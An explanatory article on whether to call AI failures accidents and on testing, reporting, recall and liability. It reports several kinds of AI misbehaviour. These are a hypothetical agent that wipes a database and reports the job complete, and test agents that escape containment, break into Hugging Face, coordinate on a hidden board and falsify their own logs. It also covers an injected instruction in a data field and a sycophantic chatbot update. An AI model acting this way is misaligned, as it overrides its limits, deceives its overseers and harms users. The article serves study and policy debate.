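# Treating AI failures as accidents: testing standards, incident reporting, recalls and liability

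## What it means to call an AI failure an accident

When an artificial-intelligence (AI) system does harm, people must decide what kind of event it was before they can decide how to respond. They often call it an accident, meaning that something in the product or its operation went wrong, that nobody wanted the result, and that the maker should find and repair the fault. Governments have long treated failures of aircraft, medical devices and cars this way. They require tests before sale, collect reports of failures and order makers to withdraw faulty products, while courts make manufacturers pay for injuries. Legislators in Europe and the United States now apply some of these remedies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and were not built for one stated use. How well the remedies suit these models depends partly on what "accident" means, and people use the word in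 more than one sense.

Suppose a mail-order firm connects an AI agent, a model that can operate software without step-by-step instruction, to its customer database and tells it to remove duplicate entries. By morning the database is empty. The log shows that the program for spotting duplicates kept returning errors. The agent then deleted all 40,000 records and marked the job as complete, since an empty database contains no duplicates.

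An engineer at the company that sells the agent calls this a defect. Nobody had tested the agent with a broken duplicate-finder or made it ask for confirmation before a mass deletion. Calling the failure an accident means treating it as the unintended result of a defect or a lapse in engineering or operation. On this view, the seller should repair the fault, add the missing test, warn its other customers and compensate the firm.

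The firm's security officer also found that an employee under notice of dismissal had typed an instruction into one customer's address field. It told any agent that read it to clear the database table. This supports classing the failure as misuse, meaning that a person used the system to do harm. The obvious responses are then to prosecute the employee and to restrict who can enter text that the agent will read.

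A safety researcher reading the same log focuses on the last entry and sees misalignment. On this reading, training rewarded the agent for finished jobs, and the agent now pursues whatever makes a job count as finished, which its developers never intended. If this is right, a confirmation prompt is a weak remedy because the agent may find a way around it. The developer would have to change the training, monitor the agent closely and perhaps keep it away from databases in the meantime.

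Finally, an economist asks why the agent had no confirmation step and learns that the seller removed it after losing customers to a rival whose agent interrupted them less. Any seller in that market would have felt the same pressure. This is the structural reading. It explains the failure by incentives and competition, and it calls for a rule that binds all sellers, so that none loses business by being careful.

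All of these people could be right about the same night. People also gave more than one explanation for the break-ins of 2026, when models undergoing security tests entered real companies' systems. They still argue over which explanation to accept, because that tends to determine who has to act and who has to pay.

### Causal stories

Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, in Political Science Quarterly (1989), set out a theory of such arguments that was later applied to AI. It starts from the observation that people put up with a bad condition as long as they attribute it to nature or luck. The condition becomes a public problem once somebody persuades them that human beings caused it and could change it. Stone calls the persuasive account a causal story. A causal story also assigns blame and establishes who is entitled to fix the problem, so every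 party to a dispute has a reason to promote its own.

Stone sorts causal stories by asking whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the consequences. The answers give four cells:

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: machines that work as designed, trained animals, people who carry out another's will | Accidental cause: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |
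| **Guided action** | Intentional cause: assault, oppression, conspiracies that succeed | Inadvertent cause: unforeseen side effects, carelessness, neglect, omission |

A textbook chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*, gives examples of four types of cause. Hurricanes and floods are accidental causes. Cigarette makers who kept selling after receiving evidence of harm are an intentional cause, and officials who apply a policy to the letter, without using their own judgement, are a mechanical one. The chapter's example of an inadvertent cause is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, an American law meant to close achievement gaps between pupils, which led schools to teach to the test and neglect art, history and music.

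In this table, Stone's accidental cause is fate, as with a hurricane, and nobody answers for it. An investigator who examines a collapsed crane assumes that somebody designed it, somebody inspected it, and one of them could have acted differently. In Stone's terms, the investigator is looking for an inadvertent cause, even if the file is labelled "accident". Product safety as a whole depends on treating failures as inadvertent rather than fated. Because "accident" can have either meaning, two people can agree that the deletion of the customer records was an accident and disagree completely about whether anyone should answer for it.

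Machines make the ambiguity worse because the scheme has no settled place for them. Stone lists machines that run amok alongside the weather. *Developing Causal Stories* instead puts machine errors under mechanical cause, and cites Hawaii's false ballistic missile alert of 2018. A person sent that alert by mistake, and officials then blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. The chapter's classification is hard to reconcile with the table, since a mechanical cause has intended consequences and nobody intended the panic. But machine errors are hard to classify, especially when the machine is an AI agent. The log of the deletion is compatible with two descriptions. If the act to explain is the deletion, which no person directed, then the agent is a machine run amok and the event belongs with earthquakes. If the act is the decision to sell an agent that could delete 40,000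 records without approval, then a person guided the action and failed to foresee the result.

### Accident, misuse and structure

For some years, writers on AI risk divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and argued that it left out a great deal. In their account, misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when people act from malice, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a flying bomb. Accidents are harms that arise when a system behaves in unintended ways. The standard example is a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and hits something.

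That broad definition of an accident covers both the untested error in the mail-order case and an agent that has acquired an aim of its own. More recent classifications tend to separate the two. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make misalignment a main category of risk, alongside misuse and the systemic effects of AI on society. They treat accidents only as an "amplifier", a factor that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. Separating defects from misalignment is useful in practice because a developer who patches a defect can expect that failure to stop, whereas an agent that pursues the wrong goal may keep pursuing it in a way the patch does not cover.

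Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the remedies that the two categories, misuse and accident, suggest. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse wants to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both focus on the last step in the causal chain and assume that harm would have been much less likely if one party had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations this assumption is false, and a different engineer would leave the risk roughly unchanged. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

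Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave two examples. In the first, no machine failed. The interlocking timetables of European railways forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation in 1914, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to bring on the First World War. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it. The second was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which had looked like a technical failure but which they traced to competitive and career pressure on the engineers.

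In the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author argue that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including risks that everyone would class as accidents or misuse, rather than a third category. The question of what share of AI risk is structural therefore has no good answer. One can instead ask how far a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. On this view, the deletion of the customer records can be an accident with structural causes.

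Zwetsloot and Dafoe also noted that within a single country, legislatures, agencies and courts often change structural pressures through regulation and legal liability, which all parties know about and accept, even if grudgingly. This blurs the contrast between an accident remedy and a structural one. If one seller decides on its own to test more thoroughly, that is more careful engineering, and the seller may lose customers by it. If the law requires the same tests of every seller, the careful firm is no longer at a disadvantage. The tests are the same in both cases, but only the legal requirement changes the competitive pressure on sellers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the main domestic obstacle was that regulators lack money and expertise. The problem is harder between countries because no authority can impose a common rule on them.

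### Whether the word excuses anyone

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) criticized the vocabulary more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. "X-risk" means existential risk, here the danger that AI destroys humanity, but most of the argument also applies to smaller failures.

Krueger argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who researched, built and deployed the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. In Krueger's view, neither good intentions nor a failure to predict exactly how the system would fail excuses them. Krueger also objected to the term "misuse", because it suggests that developers have nefarious purposes, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger instead expected somewhat selfish people to accept some risk to everybody in exchange for a large benefit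 to themselves. On this view, reckless and negligent deployment is the default for any technology whose harms may fall on outsiders, unless regulation prevents it.

Several readers, including the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth, Rohin Shah and Steven Byrnes, replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. Wentworth usually associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, and thought that most industrial accidents fit that description. Shah noted that two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, and that people call the crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounded like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts their eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives into a shop, and added that President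 Carter appointed a commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and its report assigned plenty of blame.

The evidence from usage is mixed. Olivier Coutu, who joined the discussion, reported that people in road safety are giving the word up because it is what a child says to escape blame for a broken vase. Byrnes answered that the child is asking for less blame, and that a parent who replies "you should have been more careful" accepts that it was an accident but still blames the child. The word has been disputed in medicine too, where the editorial *Medical accidents* noted that people who study traffic safety had abandoned it, and objected that doctors who kept it made their patients' losses look like fate. Aviation, however, has kept the word and investigates its accidents closely.

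Both sides argued from examples of how people talk, and no one produced a survey. The examples suggest that calling something an accident excuses nobody in trades where an inquiry routinely follows. Reformers wanted to drop the word in medicine and road safety, where most mishaps never get a formal inquiry. If that pattern holds, Krueger's worry is strongest for industries that don't routinely investigate accidents.

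Krueger conceded that Shah had made a good point and that there was a rhetorical case against "structural". But Krueger thought that talk of accidents leads people to conclude that developers need only be more careful, when incentives will push them towards less caution. Krueger later wrote that the main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed. Suppose that the generals of two warring countries each tell an AI to win, and the two systems together kill everyone. By Byrnes's definitions, neither AI did anything its designers did not want, and nobody misused either one. Byrnes still wanted to distinguish an AI that does what its designers intend from one that does what they never wanted. Krueger doubted that even this distinction was firm, since the generals did not intend extinction either, and an intention is at best an incomplete specification of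 what someone wants.

The law already has names for much of what the dichotomy omits. A comment beneath Whittlestone's post lists five grades of responsibility. A person who means to cause the harm acts with intent, and one who knows that it will follow as a side effect acts with oblique intent. A person who knows that it might follow is reckless, and one who did not know of the risk but should have is negligent. An accident is harm that nobody could have expected the person to foresee. On this scale "accident" means what Stone calls fate, and most of what interests a safety investigator falls into the other four grades. The seller who removed the confirmation step was reckless if staff knew that the agent sometimes deleted too much, and negligent if they had never thought to check.

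Both sides of this dispute have a point. Krueger is right that two categories cannot cover all the cases, and that appealing for careful engineers will fail in a market where care is a competitive disadvantage. The replies show that one can call an event an accident and still blame somebody for it. "Recklessness" would not be a good replacement for "accident". Rob Bensinger, another participant, pointed out that a researcher who hears of "recklessness risk" may look inward, find no reckless feelings and conclude that all is well, when they should be examining the AI. Calling an AI failure an accident is most defensible when it means only that nobody intended the result, and leaves open who should have prevented it.

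Shah's unease about the term "structural" has a precedent in Stone's article, which also discusses complex causes, where harm comes from a whole system that no single actor controls. Stone thought such explanations were weak in politics because they identify nobody who could take responsibility and no obvious point at which to intervene. In practice, they often serve the same purpose as blaming fate. Product-safety law avoids this weakness because it always identifies a maker.

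### Five remedies and their assumptions

In testing before release, the maker or an outside examiner runs a product under conditions like those of real use and holds it back if it fails. The tester therefore has to know how the product will be used. This is easy for a kettle but harder for a general-purpose agent, which customers may use for tasks as different as cleaning a database and negotiating with a supplier.

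Conformity assessment is the procedure a maker uses to show, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. For riskier products, an independent body often checks the evidence. The assessor judges the product against its intended purpose, which is the use the maker declares. Different requirements may therefore apply to the same product if the maker declares a different use.

Under incident reporting, makers or operators report harmful failures to an authority or a shared register. They sometimes also report near misses, which are events that could have done harm but didn't. Some schemes use no-fault reporting, which protects the person who reports from punishment, because people who expect blame keep quiet. A report is most useful to others when the failure came from a defect that an investigator can identify and another operator can look for.

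A recall is the withdrawal or correction of a product already in use because of a defect. It depends on the maker knowing of a fix and being able to get it to every copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers at once, while a carmaker cannot replace a faulty axle that way. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

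Product liability is a maker's legal duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes. In many legal systems the injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. A maker may therefore owe damages even if it bears little or no blame, and much of the argument over whether "accident" excuses anyone becomes irrelevant. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This can be difficult with a trained model because there may be no broken part to show the court, and the two sides may instead dispute what the model should have done.

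How far these assumptions hold for the mail-order firm depends on which explanation is true. If the agent mishandled an error message, an engineer can reproduce the failure, fix it and send the fix to every customer. If the dismissed employee planted an instruction, the agent may still be defective, since a seller can foresee such attempts, but a recall will do nothing about the employee. If training gave the agent the wrong aim, an engineer who reproduces the deletion has found only one effect of the fault. With a new confirmation prompt, the agent would pass the same test, but it would still have the wrong aim when the next customer gave it a different job.

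## The AI test break-ins of 2026 and how they were explained

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, although nobody had sent them there. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It could see that AI agents were responsible, but the programmer Simon Willison noted that its notice described the model behind them as "still not known". The natural explanation at the time was misuse by a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, and Hugging Face contacted the FBI. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

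### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI uses the results to judge how dangerous a model could be as a hacker and what safeguards it needs. In July, the company ran the test on several models. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

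OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. From 8 July, agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and used someone's account at a service OpenAI did not name. Dubach added up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report and got 17,613 actions. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

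The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

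OpenAI was slow to learn of its part in the attack. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer, asking whether the intruder had accessed its data. On 19 July an alarm went off about agents inside OpenAI's research network, and staff began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a week had passed by then since the attack.

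Observers immediately disagreed about whether to call the break-in an accident. Willison (2026) used the word "accidental" in the title *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The consultancy Forrester objected that the models "did not wander into Hugging Face by accident", since they had pursued a goal through a long series of steps. These descriptions are compatible, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, but the agents did not get there by chance.

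### OpenAI's account of what went wrong

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which some tasks were impossible, the models were very persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. This explanation comes close to treating the break-ins as an accident, in which several lapses happen to coincide.

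OpenAI had chosen to run the test with reduced safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The company later measured that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, but had not connected them to these tests.

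The tasks were also at fault. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym had said that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. An agent could therefore have a task with no legitimate solution and a lot of time to look for another way to succeed.

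OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May one internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. According to the company, the people leading the response to the overload did not know that the board existed or understand the significance of agents talking to one another.

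The information was available inside OpenAI but did not reach the people who made the decision, a pattern accident investigators would recognize. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says they "could have". "Should have" comes close to admitting negligence, whereas "could have" means only that things might have gone differently.

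After the break-ins, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked its weights away, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It is moving model-written code onto more strongly isolated machines with less internet access. Chain-of-thought monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New training rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping.

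### What was wrong with the models

The last of those repairs is a remedy for misalignment, a word OpenAI itself uses. The company lists four misaligned patterns: reward hacking (earning the reward for a task without doing the task as its designers intended), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to its own training. In one exercise, it asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar conduct more likely in future. OpenAI's records showed that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that helped to produce the research model. This suggests that training had strengthened the behaviour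 before the test.

The events of early July support the same conclusion. When OpenAI rebuilt the overloaded service, it blocked the routes it knew about and wiped the message board. Within two days of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. This kind of repair would have fixed a defect, but here it removed only one means of misbehaving and left the tendency to misbehave in place.

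The behaviour Wijk and colleagues describe seems stranger than ordinary cheating, because the agents attacked Hugging Face when they already knew how to produce the correct answer to any task. They had worked that out within hours of finding one another. They attacked mainly because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Many agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

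Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and left. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea. Platformer reported that the investigators' search found only three to six agents that even briefly considered telling a human.

Finding out why models act like this takes a different kind of investigation from finding the security gap they used. METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal says developers should log every case in which an agent defies its users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers should lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would first establish how the agent's reasoning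 developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and check whether the developer's planned remedy addresses it. To do this, they would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR already had cases to start from, because it had documented 44 incidents at major developers in a report that May.

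The investigation by Wijk and colleagues fell well short of this. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network and the company's planned repairs. They could not run the research model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The evidence that training caused the behaviour therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

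The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI understands it has a problem but sees it as mostly prosaic, to be fixed by closing holes and watching more closely. He did not find the "confluence" freakish, because people make mistakes, so test sets will always contain some impossible tasks, and developers deliberately train models to persist. A developer that blocks a particular cheat also still has a model that tried to cheat. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought OpenAI's list of repairs was better than expected, and OpenAI says it wants general techniques that will work on forms of misalignment nobody has seen yet. The rebuilt message board supports his point about narrow patches, but it is less relevant to the August programme, which is far broader and includes changes to training.

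Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, distrusts talk of AI "going rogue", which she said can hide the human decisions that made such an event possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, replied in effect that agents at several companies kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised.

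Both were commenting on a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and its results help distinguish between their positions. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access, so they had no containment to escape. In 10 of 122 runs, agents still took actions beyond the scope of the test. One, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, invented online identities and pressed a volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code. Some of the prompts were faulty, which supports Mitchell's explanation. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so impossible tasks cannot explain every case.

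### Competition between developers

A structural explanation starts from the fact that OpenAI decided for itself how to run a dangerous test while competing with other companies. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) traced such incidents to a system in which private companies test advanced models without legally enforceable standards for containment or oversight, and the public carries much of the risk. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quoted a post in which Representative Greg Casar blamed both speed and the lack of rules. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the pace of development and the cost of computing are also squeezing the researchers who evaluate these models.

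OpenAI says its repairs were significantly expensive and delayed its research. A developer that made such repairs alone could fall behind its rivals, so it is plausible that competition helped keep the tests running in June and July. But no published document shows that anyone at OpenAI let the run continue to save time. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's decisions, and OpenAI's report does not discuss commercial pressure.

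Competition may explain some of the haste, but not all the evidence supports that explanation. Hobbhahn observed that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't. The UK institute sells no models and has no competitors, yet it also ran its test without purpose-built, real-time monitoring of the agents. Inexperience with a new kind of hazard would produce the same lapse.

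### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It added a fourth case on 9 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

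A configuration error had connected these models to the open internet, so they had not broken out of anything. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from late August, located the error in an outside supplier's test environment. This is a classic accident, in which someone sets up the equipment wrongly and the operator acts on false information.

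In its September assessment, Anthropic still cited the misconfiguration as a cause but added misaligned behaviour as another. It found that the models had seen evidence that their environment was real, discounted it, and pursued their tasks recklessly. On these findings, the misconfiguration does not excuse what the models did after seeing that evidence. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, whereas records were falsified in the OpenAI case.

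noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the September document contradicts the July explanation. It is better to read them as answers to different questions. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real companies, and the misalignment explains why it carried on once there were signs that they were real. Each calls for its own repair. Correcting the settings would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have changed how a model weighs such evidence when a customer gives it internet access on purpose. Anthropic has since agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information.

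As in Anthropic's case, a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Google also confirmed a breakout, which The Indian Express reported in September 2026 under the title *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Scientific American against lumping these events together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had left a connection open by mistake, and the UK institute had opened one deliberately. Martin said the common factor was that nobody was monitoring them.

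### Which remedies would have worked in July

Better monitoring probably had the best chance of preventing the break-in. OpenAI calculates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors knowing what happened in the incident. A page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, people investigated an alert but let the run continue. The new duty to pause within 30 minutes might therefore have mattered more than the monitor. In October, METR also reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system OpenAI used in July and had found several new weaknesses.

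Stronger isolation would have stopped this attack if it had held, but OpenAI had tested its barriers and the agents still got through, using flaws nobody knew about. The researchers Axios interviewed for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat as agents improve. Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would probably have kept most of the agents away from the message board. But a developer cannot always tell beforehand which tasks are impossible, and the British test suggests that some agents would have strayed anyway. Better training is the most fundamental remedy, but it has the least evidence behind it. "Currently we don't know how to get rid of it," Hobbhahn said of the behaviour.

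Product-safety remedies work less well here. There would have been little to recall, because the research model had no users outside OpenAI. The company shut the model down in the last week of July, after the harm was done. Even an earlier shutdown might not have been enough, because on 19 July a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain access to OpenAI's systems.

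Liability might have made OpenAI more careful in advance, and Martin thought that clearer civil liability could help with failures in testing. But Hugging Face's natural complaint is that OpenAI ran a dangerous activity carelessly, because Hugging Face was a bystander and no product that OpenAI had sold caused the harm. The alert of 27 June would be important evidence for that complaint.

A duty to report incidents looks more promising, because there was much to report before July. In May, agents in an unrelated training experiment had used other people's exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face. This was a clear near miss, and a report of it could have alerted Hugging Face to the risk. But a company can only report what its managers recognise as an incident, and OpenAI's managers did not recognise this one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*,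 even calls the break-in lucky, because without it outsiders would never have heard of the failures inside the company.

Existing and proposed rules would probably not have required such a notice. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require reports only of a few grave events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a structured test. California found that its existing law did not require a report either. OpenAI did notify the EU, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* doubted that Europe's reporting rules apply to an unreleased model. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams proposed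 a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, because everyone who had examined this one had done so with OpenAI's consent. Such a body would have acted too late to prevent the break-in, but it could have investigated the training and management decisions that Wijk and colleagues had to leave out.

Many politicians first asked for more testing. Casar called for regular, mandatory, independent safety tests, and Senator Maria Cantwell used the break-in to argue for a strong federal testing apparatus at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. If the law tied such tests to a model's release, they would never have applied to the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol underwent an outside evaluation before deployment, and METR published a summary of it on 26 June, less than two weeks before the agents reached the internet. The test itself created the danger in this case,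 and an official tester who switched off the same safeguards and used the same barriers would have run the same risk.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had described this problem eighteen months earlier. Crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials all come before sale because the main danger is to the consumer. An AI model can endanger outsiders while its developer is still training it or using it internally, and a thief can steal it before its release. METR still thought tests before release were probably necessary. It also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, no later than when staff start to use a model widely, to monitor models in-house, and to disclose more about the models they keep private. It compared this with the security that governments require of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, long before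 any product exists.

METR (2026) has since tried another arrangement, in which an assessor periodically examines a whole company, including its unreleased models. OpenAI took part in the first round, which produced the May 2026 report of 44 incidents. OpenAI trained the research model in May and June, too late for that round, and by the second week of July the model's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

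## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the limits of testing before release

In April 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put an update to ChatGPT through its usual pre-release checks, saw good results and released it to everyone. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had started to flatter its users.

The technical term for this fault is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern of single-mindedly pursuing human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems, the updated GPT-4o went beyond flattering users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

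### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI develops such updates by testing many small changes to training separately, combining them into one model and evaluating the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

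Engineers are familiar with machines that fail even though their parts passed inspection, but OpenAI had tested the complete model too. The results of its automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

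The company also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these dealt mostly with malicious users, and the update was a danger to people who meant no harm. OpenAI tested for some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used those tests more to follow progress than to stop a launch. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI said that some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch thought this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but sycophancy was not explicitly on the list of things to look for. According to The Decoder's summary, The New York Times later reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. That version had won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and management approved it to favour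 engagement.

The difference affects how to classify the failure. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI lacked a way to measure the problem, and the natural fix is to add one. If they correctly identified the fault, the company had the information and overrode it for commercial reasons, which fits the structural reading better and is closer to recklessness. In both accounts, good user data outweighed the experts' doubts, and OpenAI conceded that launching was "the wrong call".

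OpenAI had also received a warning from outside the company. The newspaper investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails arrived before the April update, so the update probably aggravated an existing problem.

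OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version. In its shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

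The company then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and said that behavioural problems, including deception and personality, could now block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice the difference.

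### What a testing standard has to specify

A useful standard for ladders would specify the property to be tested, such as bearing weight without bending, and the test conditions, including the angle of the ladder and the rung that carries the load. It would also set the weight a ladder must bear to pass and specify whether the maker or an outside laboratory does the test. A standard for AI models likewise has to specify the property, the population of inputs, the pass mark and the tester.

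OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not test for it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. Outsiders now test for sycophancy routinely. The security company Gray Swan includes it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, where Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% in November 2026. Many product standards have grown this way, with a new test added after each new kind of failure, which protects later users but not the first people affected.

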